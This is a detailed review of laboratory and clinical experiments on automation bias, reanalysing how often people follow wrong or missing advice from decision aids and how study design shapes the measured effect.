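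Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, or 41%. Students without it, who did the same joystick task, missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Because the aid was assigned at random, the difference of 38 percentage points is good evidence that it caused the extra omissions.

Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). Of the 39 students, one followed none and 23% followed all six. Skitka reports no rate of these commission errors for unaided students, arguing that nobody can follow an instruction that does not exist. But the investigators could have counted how often unaided students pressed the wrong button at those moments. The rate was probably close to zero in this simple task.

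The totals in the NASA report allow a further check:

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid gave right instruction | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave wrong instruction | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The 6.00 does not appear in the report, but the unaided total adds up (apart from rounding) only if unaided students got credit for all six of these events. Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on the six silent events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, and only 59% fits the total in the table. The 65% may be a mistake, since it matches the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

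Students with the aid did better overall, even though it was wrong in 12% of events. In the NASA figures, students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed, whereas the abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with a very but not perfectly reliable aid. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per event when it was right and subtracted about 0.52 when it was wrong, so its advantage would disappear at a failure rate of about 20% if students behaved the same way. They might not, because people may check more when an aid fails more often.

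### Prescribing with right, wrong and no alerts

Lyell and colleagues assigned incorrect alerts to some scenarios, in which the software failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. Other scenarios had no alerts, and in these the students knew that nothing was checking their prescriptions.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students failed to catch the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
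| Students left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Incorrect alerts therefore raised the omission error rate by 28.7 percentage points and the commission error rate by 56.9 points. The paper reports the first result as "28.7% more" errors, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is 58%, from 49.1% to 77.8%. Unlike the flight experiment, this trial has a control for commission errors, because a student without alerts can also leave out a safe medicine by mistake or through excess caution.

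In the simpler scenarios without interruptions, 55 of the 120 students missed the danger when they had no alerts, and 95 missed it when the alerts were wrong. At least 40 students must therefore have caught the danger without alerts and missed it with wrong ones. We cannot tell whether the alerts caused any particular student's error, because each student saw different scenarios in the two conditions and one may have been harder. But random assignment spread the difficulty evenly across the conditions, so chance differences in difficulty are very unlikely to explain 40 extra misses. Wrong advice can therefore cause people to make errors they would otherwise avoid.

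Excluding some students from part of the analysis weakens the randomisation. In a third of the scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted students while they were looking up a medicine. Students who looked nothing up were never interrupted, and Lyell and colleagues left them out of the results for those scenarios. This removed 36 of the 120 students from the condition without alerts but only 4 from the one with incorrect alerts. People who look nothing up are probably less careful, so the exclusions may have made the unaided students appear better than they were. The exclusions make little difference to the findings, since incorrect alerts still add 30 points of omission errors and 59 points of commission errors when all the interrupted scenarios are left out.

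The results also show what happens when investigators leave out the unaided condition. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice has two parts:

accuracy(right) − accuracy(wrong) = [accuracy(right) − accuracy(unaided)] + [accuracy(unaided) − accuracy(wrong)]

The first bracket is the benefit that people lose when the aid is wrong, and the second is the harm compared with having no aid. For dangerous medicines the equation is 69.5 = 40.8 + 28.7. An investigator who compared right alerts only with wrong ones would have reported a fall of 69.5 points, more than twice the harm. For safe medicines it is 59.0 = 2.1 + 56.9, so nearly the whole fall is harm. Because the same students produced both results with the same software, readers have no standard correction to apply to a study without an unaided control.

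### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these readings with readings made without AI.

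| Radiologists | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The falls in accuracy are so large that wrong suggestions probably did some harm, but we can't tell from the table how much. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the 12 images correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 percentage points. If they would have rated 30% correctly, wrong suggestions lowered it by about 10 points, and the other 50 points of the fall came from not having the help of correct suggestions. Any difference in difficulty between these 12 images and the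 rest also affects the size of the fall.

The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell the least, but the table doesn't establish that experience protects against wrong suggestions. Experienced readers probably do better unaided, so less of their fall comes from losing the help of correct suggestions. Suppose that, unaided, they would rate 75% of the 12 images correctly and inexperienced readers would rate 45% correctly. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered the experienced readers' accuracy by 29.5 percentage points and the inexperienced readers' by 25.2. These unaided figures are invented, but they are consistent with the table.

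The direction of the errors is better evidence on experience, because errors that lean towards the suggestion are a sign of its influence. Dratsch and colleagues scored how strongly readers followed suggestions that were too high on the scale. The average score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones. But inexperienced readers may rate such images too high even without a suggestion, and a set of unaided readings would have shown whether they do.

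### Doctors and erroneous language-model advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. The investigators randomly gave half the doctors access to unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The others had access to ChatGPT recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and the doctors could also use conventional reference sources.

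Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the doctors' diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who were offered unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who were offered some erroneous ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. On the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

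The 14-point fall is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, scores fell by about 28 points on each case with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on those three cases fell by about 40 points. Both estimates are rough, because a doctor who notices one error may check the next recommendation more closely.

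*Trust or Verify?*, the trial's public registration, lists two groups, both with ChatGPT, so there was again no unaided group. If we again assume that the errors did not affect the other three cases, doctors scored about 62% where the advice was wrong (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), about 23 points below the group given correct advice. If they would have scored 75% on these cases without ChatGPT, the errors lowered their scores by 13 points, and the other 10 points were the lost benefit of correct advice. If they would have scored 60% without ChatGPT, the errors did not lower their scores below the unaided level.

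Qazi and colleagues conclude that erroneous recommendations significantly degrade doctors' diagnostic performance. This is right when the comparison is with error-free recommendations. That comparison helps show how much a fault in a system already in use would matter, but it does not show that doctors would do better without the system. Sánchez classes results from trials without the necessary comparison as signals, which can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

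### Physicians who could learn that the aid was wrong

In all these experiments, participants made one decision per case and received little or no feedback on whether it was right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians correct their reliance on an AI when they can see the results. In two online experiments, 105 and 118 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels attributed to an AI classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as hardly sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

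The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the right answer was 50 on the 0-to-100 scale that the physicians used afterwards to judge the drug's effectiveness. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the right answer was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled hardly sensitive |
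|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians gave the drug less often to patients with the less favourable label and judged it less effective for them. Since the two kinds of patient were otherwise identical, the labels caused the difference. This comparison does not need an unaided group.

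Vinas and colleagues conclude that the physicians failed to learn from the evidence. But in the first experiment, following the labels made the evidence misleading. Physicians treated fewer of the "hardly sensitive" patients, so about 48% of them would recover (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.557), compared with 65% of the "highly sensitive" ones, and the raw recovery rates seemed to confirm the labels. To avoid being misled, a physician had to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, and the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

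The second experiment is stronger evidence. The average physician left 19 of the 30 "hardly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients. Physicians still rated the drug at 47. The AI label may not have caused this rating, because earlier research found that people overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway. The experiment had no group that saw no labels, so only the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings can be attributed to the labels.

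It is also unclear whether the effect has anything to do with automation. Vinas and colleagues had previously run the task with members of the public, without attributing the classification to an AI, and got similar results. To separate the influence of an AI from that of any label, they would need another group that believed the labels came from a human expert.

The researchers consider the objection that deferring to the labels may have been sensible, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and generally have good reason to trust established classifications. They reply that the physicians should at least have judged the drug by the recoveries they saw. This reply is convincing for the second experiment but less so for the first, where the physicians had few untreated patients for comparison.

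### Reviews of the experiments

The published experiments provide less evidence of harm than their number suggests. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* cites the systematic review by Goddard and colleagues as covering 74 papers and describing automation bias as a "fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". But the Goddard review's pooled risk ratio for wrong advice against no advice, the 1.26 quoted earlier, comes from only four healthcare studies. A later systematic review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) covers 40 studies, few of which tested the bias against a control. Lyell and Coiera found the bias in some single-task experiments but not in others, and thought the difference might depend on how hard the automation's output is to check.

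The ratio of 1.26 also cannot serve as a general estimate of the effect. In the prescribing experiment, the ratio was 1.6 for omission errors and 8.7 for commission errors. In the flight experiment, it was about 14 for omission errors, mainly because unaided students made almost none. As with the two groups in the eardrum study, the ranking of the two experiments depends on the measure. The aid added more omission errors in the flight task, 38 percentage points against 29 in the prescribing task. As a share of the events that unaided students got right, however, the increase was larger in the prescribing task, at 56% against 39%. Lyell and colleagues decline to infer a rate for hospitals from their figures, because it would vary with the prescribers, their tasks and the accuracy of the software.

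## Laboratory settings that raise or lower the measured effect

Two laboratory trials of the same aid can give different rates of over-reliance because investigators decide how often the aid fails, how many cases each person works through and the consequences of getting a case wrong. To find out how much each choice matters, investigators have to vary one setting inside a single experiment and keep the rest the same. Comparing published trials does not show this, since they differ in many ways at once.

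Even then, a setting can make people worse at the task whether or not they have the aid. Suppose that people working without a time limit err in 20% of cases unaided and in 45% of cases with wrong advice, and that a countdown raises these figures to 35% and 60%. More people now end up with the wrong answer, but wrong advice still adds 25 percentage points, so the countdown has not changed the effect of the advice. To see this, investigators have to compare two differences:

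change in effect = (wrong-advice errors − unaided errors, with countdown) − (wrong-advice errors − unaided errors, without countdown)

Testing whether a laboratory setting changes the effect of wrong advice requires four groups instead of two, and each must be twice as large to give the same precision. If 120 people are enough to detect the effect itself, it takes 480 to detect an equally large change in it, and 1,920 to detect a change half that size. Several experiments on these settings had about 50 participants and no unaided group, so they give only a rough idea of whether a setting raises or lowers the effect.

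### How often the aid fails

Someone who has just caught an aid in an error has more reason to check its next output than someone who has seen a hundred correct outputs, who may be right not to check. Checking is worth the time only if errors are common or serious enough, so a sensible participant may check everything in a laboratory trial with frequent planted errors and nothing when using an aid that rarely fails.

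Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied the pattern of an automated routine's failures as well as their number. Forty people ran a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while the routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. Its reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting the malfunctions it missed.

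Some of the routines with constant reliability had low reliability, so frequent failures may not be enough to keep people alert, and changes in reliability seem to matter too. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing. A trial without competing tasks can therefore find almost no over-reliance, even if busier people would monitor the same automation badly.

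In Skitka's flight experiment, students with the monitoring aid did not track the moving target any better than those without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult. These results give little support to the explanation that people stop checking to free their attention for other tasks.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested an automated system that failed only once. Participants were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session or if they had other tasks to do. A single failure is closer to what people experience when working with a good aid, but it provides little data per person. Suppose that 10% of people miss a fault unaided and 30% miss it with an aid that fails to flag it. With one fault per person, investigators need about 59 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six faults per person, they need about 20 per group, assuming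 the same correlation of 0.2 between one person's decisions as earlier.

The smaller sample is only worthwhile if people respond to the sixth failure as they did to the first. Investigators can check this by separately reporting how participants responded to the first failure, which no earlier failure could have influenced.

A trial in which the aid makes errors more often than it does in use can overstate how often the aid leads to wrong decisions, while understating how often people follow an error when one occurs. Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong in use and people follow 80% of them, but 30% are wrong in the trial and people follow 40% of them. There would be 12 wrong decisions per 100 cases in the trial, compared with 1.6 in use, even though people in the trial followed errors at half the rate.

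In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but they also received twice as much wrong advice, so the difference does not show that they relied on the aid more. If both groups had followed 30% of wrong outputs, bad advice would have caused 12 errors per 100 cases in the 60% group and 6 in the 80% group.

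Studies conflict on whether it matters when the AI's errors come. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the original report of the annotation experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In that experiment, 2,784 online workers checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The first three were either all correct or all incorrect, and this made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the other seven. But Beck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Dratsch and colleagues used the same order, starting with ten correct suggestions, which may have increased the errors they measured.

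One possible reason for the conflict is that an error can only make people suspicious if they notice it. Participants in the annotation experiment judged only about two thirds of the later suggestions correctly, so many probably missed some of the early errors too.

### Length of the task series

Experiments on AI advice often give each participant between 20 and 50 tasks in a row. People who get tired or bored may stop thinking about each case and accept whatever the aid suggests. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, asked whether earlier findings of over-reliance come partly from this repetition.

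In one study, 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from a list of five. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography. The tasks came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction per block, so the investigators could track over-reliance from block to block. They measured it as the share of participants who agreed with the wrong prediction. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. In both groups, some participants also saw an explanation highlighting words that had influenced the prediction.

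The regression in the paper gives these estimates:

| Condition | Over-reliance in first block | Over-reliance in last block |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, with or without explanations | 47% | 60% |
| Short sessions with explanations | 58% | 71% |
| Short sessions without explanations | 56% | 51% |

Over-reliance rose by 13 percentage points during a single session, but short sessions did not clearly reduce it. Zhang and colleagues report that participants in short sessions over-relied significantly more on average than those in the single session. In the regression estimates, this difference comes from participants who saw explanations. Those who did not see them averaged about 54%, nearly the same as in the single session.

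The evidence for a difference between short and single sessions is also weaker than it appears in the regression. Each condition had about 12 people, so one person's answer moves the figure for a block by about 8 points. The regression treats the ten blocks as separate observations, although the same dozen people produced all ten, so a condition that happened to include a few trusting people would look different in every block. When Zhang and colleagues compared participants instead of blocks, they found no significant difference between single and short sessions (p = 0.21). This problem affects the rise over time less, because the same people are compared early and late.

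The cause of the rise is still unclear. Participants may have become tired or come to trust a model that was right four times out of five. Tired people might also make more mistakes without advice, and the experiment had no unaided group to measure this. However, agreement with all predictions, most of which were right, rose by about 11 points over the 50 tasks, whereas careless guessing would have lowered it. In the single session, the estimated time per task fell from 24 seconds to about 10. Participants therefore seem to have relied on the model more and read less.

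The short sessions were meant to separate tiredness from growing trust, but they may not have made the work less tiring. Participants still had 50 tasks to do, and their comments show that having so many sessions annoyed them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their study does not settle whether a long series of tasks causes over-reliance or only reveals over-reliance that would happen anyway.

A better test would give everyone the same ten final tasks with the aid. One group would do them after 40 tasks with the aid, another after 40 tasks without it, and a third with no earlier tasks. If tiredness causes over-reliance, both groups that did 40 tasks first should over-rely on the aid. If experience with the aid is the cause, only the group that had it for the earlier tasks too should do so. The 40 unaided tasks also give participants practice, so the investigators would need to measure how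 well each group does without advice.

An experiment by Parasuraman and Mouloua (1996) suggests that time spent with automation itself affects how well people detect its failures. All groups detected failures poorly during their first 40 minutes with the system. Two groups then did the task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures. The manual work was not a rest, so recovery from tiredness is an unlikely explanation. If a study mixes aided and unaided cases in one session, the unaided cases will probably make participants more alert on the aided ones.

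### Answering before or after the advice

People who see the advice first can anchor on it, meaning they treat it as a starting point and adjust too little. Asking them to answer first should reduce over-reliance, because they must look at the evidence themselves and then notice when the advice differs from their answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found this kind of effect in an experiment on nutrition assessment. They tested several interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that asked people for their own answer first. Because they tested the interfaces as a set, their main result does not show how much asking for an answer first contributed on its own.

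Requiring people to answer before they see the aid's output can also increase under-reliance, because they may defend an answer once they have given it. Suppose this reduces the number of wrong outputs they accept from 12 to 8 in every 100 cases, but also reduces the number of their own mistakes they correct after seeing the output from 18 to 12. Over-reliance falls by a third, but people make two more errors in every 100 cases.

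Whether a trial should ask for a first answer before showing the advice depends on the aid. A prescribing alert appears after the doctor has entered an order, so a first answer is part of normal use. A sepsis alert can arrive before the doctor has thought about sepsis. An experiment that asks for a diagnosis before showing such an alert will probably find less over-reliance than the alert causes in normal use. The West Point experiment asked for a first answer, but the flight and mammography experiments showed the advice straight away, which is another reason not to compare their rates directly.

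Researchers who need participants' first answers to calculate switching can ask a randomly chosen half for them. If both halves reach the same final answers, asking did not affect the result. If the final answers differ, the half that was not asked gives the better estimate of the effect of an aid that shows its advice from the start.

### The effort of checking and correcting

People have less reason to reject a suggestion if rejecting it creates work. Beck and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of the participants to find and enter the correct value whenever they marked an AI figure as incorrect. The other half just moved on. Marking a figure as correct was equally easy for everyone. The investigators had made up the AI's output and scored only the last seven figures, four of them wrong.

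The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that participants who had to enter a correct value accepted more wrong figures. But they also rejected fewer right ones, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). In a regression that allowed for age, attitudes and other differences, accuracy was the same in both groups. The extra effort seems to have made participants more willing to answer "correct", whether the figure was right or wrong.

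Whether such a requirement is harmful therefore depends on the failure rate. If f is the failure rate, b the rise in wrong suggestions accepted and a the fall in right suggestions rejected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − f) × a − f × b

The failure rate f was 4/7 in the experiment, so the 2-point rise in accuracy means that a, the gain on correct suggestions, was larger than b, the loss on wrong ones. If b was 1 point, for example, a was 6. With these values and a failure rate of 5%, the requirement would raise accuracy by 5.65 points, because nearly all suggestions would be right. The additional accepted errors could still do harm, because one missed error in an emissions report may matter more than several needless corrections.

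The fall in needless corrections may have a separate cause. Someone who has to enter the correct value must search the table for it, and may find that the AI's figure was right after all. The requirement means that reporting an error takes more effort, but it also forces people to check. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those that the first group rejects.

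The difficulty of checking seems to matter more than the effort of correcting. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules. Error types were not randomly assigned to tables, and there were only a handful of tables, so other features of the tables may have contributed to these gaps. There was also no group that worked without suggestions. People who do not understand a rule might get the same tables wrong on their own, in which case the 69% failure rate is not evidence of automation bias.

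Making a task harder does not always increase automation bias. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the investigators expected interruptions and more complex scenarios to increase errors caused by wrong or missing alerts, but neither did. The paper also reports that interventions to reduce over-reliance, including those that encourage people to verify the output, have had little success so far.

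Some investigators instead make accepting a suggestion take more work. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether students would accept fewer bad suggestions if they had to explain in writing why they accepted them. Students received eight suggestions from a language model for improving their own proposals, four sound and four deliberately flawed. In the comparison group, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately without giving reasons. Another group could accept all, some or none of the suggestions, but a configuration error prevented those who chose "some" from selecting more than one. The investigators therefore used this group only as a descriptive baseline for how selective students were overall.

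Separate decisions on each suggestion matter because the total number accepted is a poor measure of over-reliance. If justification reduced the number of suggestions students accepted from six to four, they might have dropped two flawed suggestions or two sound ones. Investigators have to count accepted flawed and sound suggestions separately to find out which they dropped.

Investigators should also record how much people check rather than rely on the effort they report. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and less burdened, even in cases where they changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

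### Accountability

Accountability means that people expect to explain their decisions to someone else. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, quotes Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), who define accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complicated ways. If so, people who expect to be questioned should check an aid's output more often.

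Wilkins reports that in the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, accountable participants made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable. Wilkins found only one other published study of accountability with automation, a combat experiment by Shah and Bliss (2017) that used aids with 60% and 80% reliability. Among students who were not accountable, those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but there was no such difference among accountable students.

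That second result is hard to interpret. If the 52 students were divided evenly, each of the four conditions had 13 people, too few to show that two groups perform equally well. Accountability could also have removed the difference by lowering performance with the better aid instead of raising it with the worse one. To show that accountability reduces over-reliance, the investigators would need the rate at which each group followed wrong advice.

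Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary of studies with students and commercial pilots, also bases its conclusion on people who felt accountable.

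The finding about pilots who felt accountable is much weaker evidence than the finding about pilots who were assigned to be accountable, because careful pilots may already have been more likely to feel accountable. If so, telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would achieve nothing. It may also be that professional pilots already feel accountable for their flights, so the investigators' instructions added little. In that case, accountability does reduce errors, but an experiment can show this only with people who do not yet feel accountable.

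How investigators create accountability also matters. Wilkins notes that in earlier research the experimenter was present and posed as an authority figure, so some of the effect may have come from being watched. In his own experiment, 40 people played a computer simulation with an automated partner. He told half to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in their ratings of accountability or workload. However, people who believe that nobody is collecting data may also conclude that their performance does not matter. The experiment also did not measure responses to wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about over-reliance.

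A general reminder of responsibility may be too weak. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, some participants read that they were responsible for the decision, others that the system could make errors, and a control group read neither. The investigators counted how often participants clicked on pages with detailed information:

| Instruction | Participants | Average clicks on detail pages |
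|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28 | 12.5 |
| Responsible for the decision | 32 | 14.5 |
| System can make errors | 33 | 22.1 |

The responsibility message added about 2 clicks, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to 11. The error warning added about 10, with an interval from just above 0 to 19. These estimates are calculated from the published averages and their spread. The warning therefore probably led to more checking, but the study is too small to tell whether the responsibility message did. More clicks do not necessarily mean that people caught more errors.

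Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect from money, another possible motive for care. They offered half of their annotators a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and most people could not win it, so a larger one might still work.

### Who takes part and what kind of AI they use

Professionals know more than students or online workers, so they should be better at spotting bad advice. But they may also have learned that their aids are usually right, and may have less time to question them. Published comparisons do not show which influence is stronger. Experienced radiologists lost less accuracy than beginners when suggestions were wrong, but in the eardrum study, whether doctors or students ranked higher depended on the formula used.

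Researchers cannot randomly assign years of experience. They can compare professionals with less experienced participants more fairly by choosing cases that each group gets right equally often without the aid, such as 70% of the time, even if the professionals then need harder cases. Both groups then start with the same share of correct answers that the aid could turn into wrong ones. Differences between the groups in age, training or attitude can still affect the comparison.

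How investigators recruit novices also changes the result. Before the annotation experiment, Beck and colleagues surveyed attitudes to AI in a sample representative of American adults. Participants who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer of its errors. Too few survey participants returned for the main task, so the investigators recruited more workers from the same website. These 1,554 people, more than half of the final sample, performed like the survey participants most favourable to AI. A trial that recruits online in the usual way may therefore find more over-reliance than one with a representative sample of the public.

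A simulated AI lets researchers control every error, but an invented error may be easier or harder to catch than a real one. Real aids also tend to fail on difficult cases, where people agree with wrong advice more often but the advice adds fewer errors to those they would make unaided. A simulated AI that errs on easier cases can therefore lower the measured rate of agreement with wrong advice and raise the measured number of added errors.

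Researchers can keep some realism without giving up control. Beck and colleagues modelled their false figures on errors that language models had made when extracting data from the same kind of report. Zhang and colleagues used the output of a real model, which was right in 86% of its test cases, but chose and arranged the tasks so that it was right in exactly 80% of them. Neither experiment compared a real AI with a simulated one, so they do not show how much difference this choice makes.

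### Time pressure

Checking advice takes time, so people in a hurry will probably follow it more often. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is particularly strong under time pressure, in ambiguous cases, and with interfaces that encourage people to accept the output by default. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people stuck more closely to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide.

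The pathology experiment partly conflicts with this, because a countdown left the rate of automation bias unchanged, although the errors were larger. The conflict may come from the measure, which ignores the size of an error. It may also come from the length of the countdown, since ten seconds may be enough for an experienced pathologist to judge an image but not for a doctor to look up a medicine.

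People can also hurry without being told to. During Zhang's single session, participants more than halved their time per task, and in the annotation experiment those who took longer overall accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The second finding is an association, since careful people may both work slowly and notice more errors. To test the effect of time pressure, investigators must assign the time limit at random and include an unaided group with the same limit.

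### Direction and strength of the evidence

The directions of effect below apply to the rate at which people follow wrong advice or miss what the aid fails to flag. They can differ for other measures.

| Setting | Likely direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability that changes during the session | Lower | Moderate: a direct test with 40 people who also had other tasks |
| More frequent errors at a constant rate | Probably lower | Weak: the argument is plausible, but constant low reliability did not keep people alert |
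| Correct outputs first, errors later | Conflicting | No effect among 2,784 annotators, but more reliance in an earlier experiment |
| Other tasks at the same time | Higher | Moderate: consistent in flight simulations, but interruptions had no effect in prescribing |
| Longer task series | Probably higher | Weak: Zhang and colleagues could not separate tiredness from growing trust |
| Answering before seeing the advice | Probably lower | Weak to moderate: the main experiment tested several interfaces together |
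| Extra effort to correct the aid | Slightly higher | Moderate: a large randomised experiment, but one task and no unaided group |
| Assigned accountability | Lower for students, unknown for professionals | Conflicting: no significant effect among pilots |
| Professionals instead of novices | Unknown | Comparisons are not randomised and depend on the measure |
| Real instead of simulated AI | Unknown | Depends on which cases the real AI gets wrong |
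| Time pressure | Probably higher | Conflicting: the pathology experiment found larger errors but no higher rate |

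## How laboratory results compare with results at work

Investigators can check directly whether a laboratory result holds at work by having the same people judge the same cases in both places. They have done this mainly in mammography, because hospitals keep the images and later learn which women had cancer. These comparisons measure how accurately radiologists read mammograms, not how often they follow an aid's wrong mark. They still matter for automation bias, because the number of errors an aid adds depends on how many errors people would make without it.

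### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms that they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read. Both sets contained more cancers than ordinary screening does. The radiologists' decisions in the clinic were significantly better than their decisions in the laboratory (p = 0.035) and varied less between radiologists.

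Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency. Ten Australian screen readers each reread 200 mammograms they had reported in the previous five years. They were somewhat more accurate in the test sessions than in their original reports, but the difference was significant for only three readers. To explain the conflict with Gur's results, Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory. If that is the reason, Gur's "laboratory effect" is partly due to removing a decision aid.

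The way Soh and colleagues chose the cases may also have produced the improvement through regression to the mean, in which results picked for being unusually bad tend to be followed by better ones. They tried to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed clinical sensitivity at about 50%. A reader with an 80% chance of finding any given cancer should find 16 of those 20 on a second reading without having become any better. Cancers that a reader has missed are usually harder than average, so the real rise would be smaller. But five other readers, whose earlier decisions had not determined the selection, had a median sensitivity of 70% on one of the sets.

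Soh's study also suggests that the room where readers take the test matters little. Five readers took it both in their own clinic and in a laboratory. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with their original reports was 0.72 in the clinic and 0.73 in the laboratory. Agreement was 0.77 when other readers read one set twice under identical conditions. It was lowest, at 0.69, among the five readers who did not get the women's earlier mammograms. In a laboratory trial, giving participants the information they have at work is probably more important than copying their workplace.

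A laboratory trial may rank individuals differently from their results at work, even if group averages are similar. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 American radiologists' test results with their clinical records in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*. The rank correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall), and neither was clearly different from zero. The correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 in test sets with 15 cancers, many of them hard to see, but correlations were close to zero in sets with 30 cancers.

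Some of this weakness comes from the clinical records, which contained an average of only 26 cancers per radiologist. With so few cases, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers in the long run could easily score anywhere from 74% to 100%. Rankings would therefore differ between the two settings even if each radiologist were equally good in both. On the same mammograms, group sensitivity was almost identical, at 72% to 83% across the test sets and 73% to 83% in the clinic. The study is a reason not to use a short test to identify which radiologists an aid will mislead, but it does not show that such a test gets a group's average wrong.

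### Rare cancers and the prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. About half of the cases in a reader study may contain cancer, compared with a few per thousand in screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this difference affects radiologists at work.

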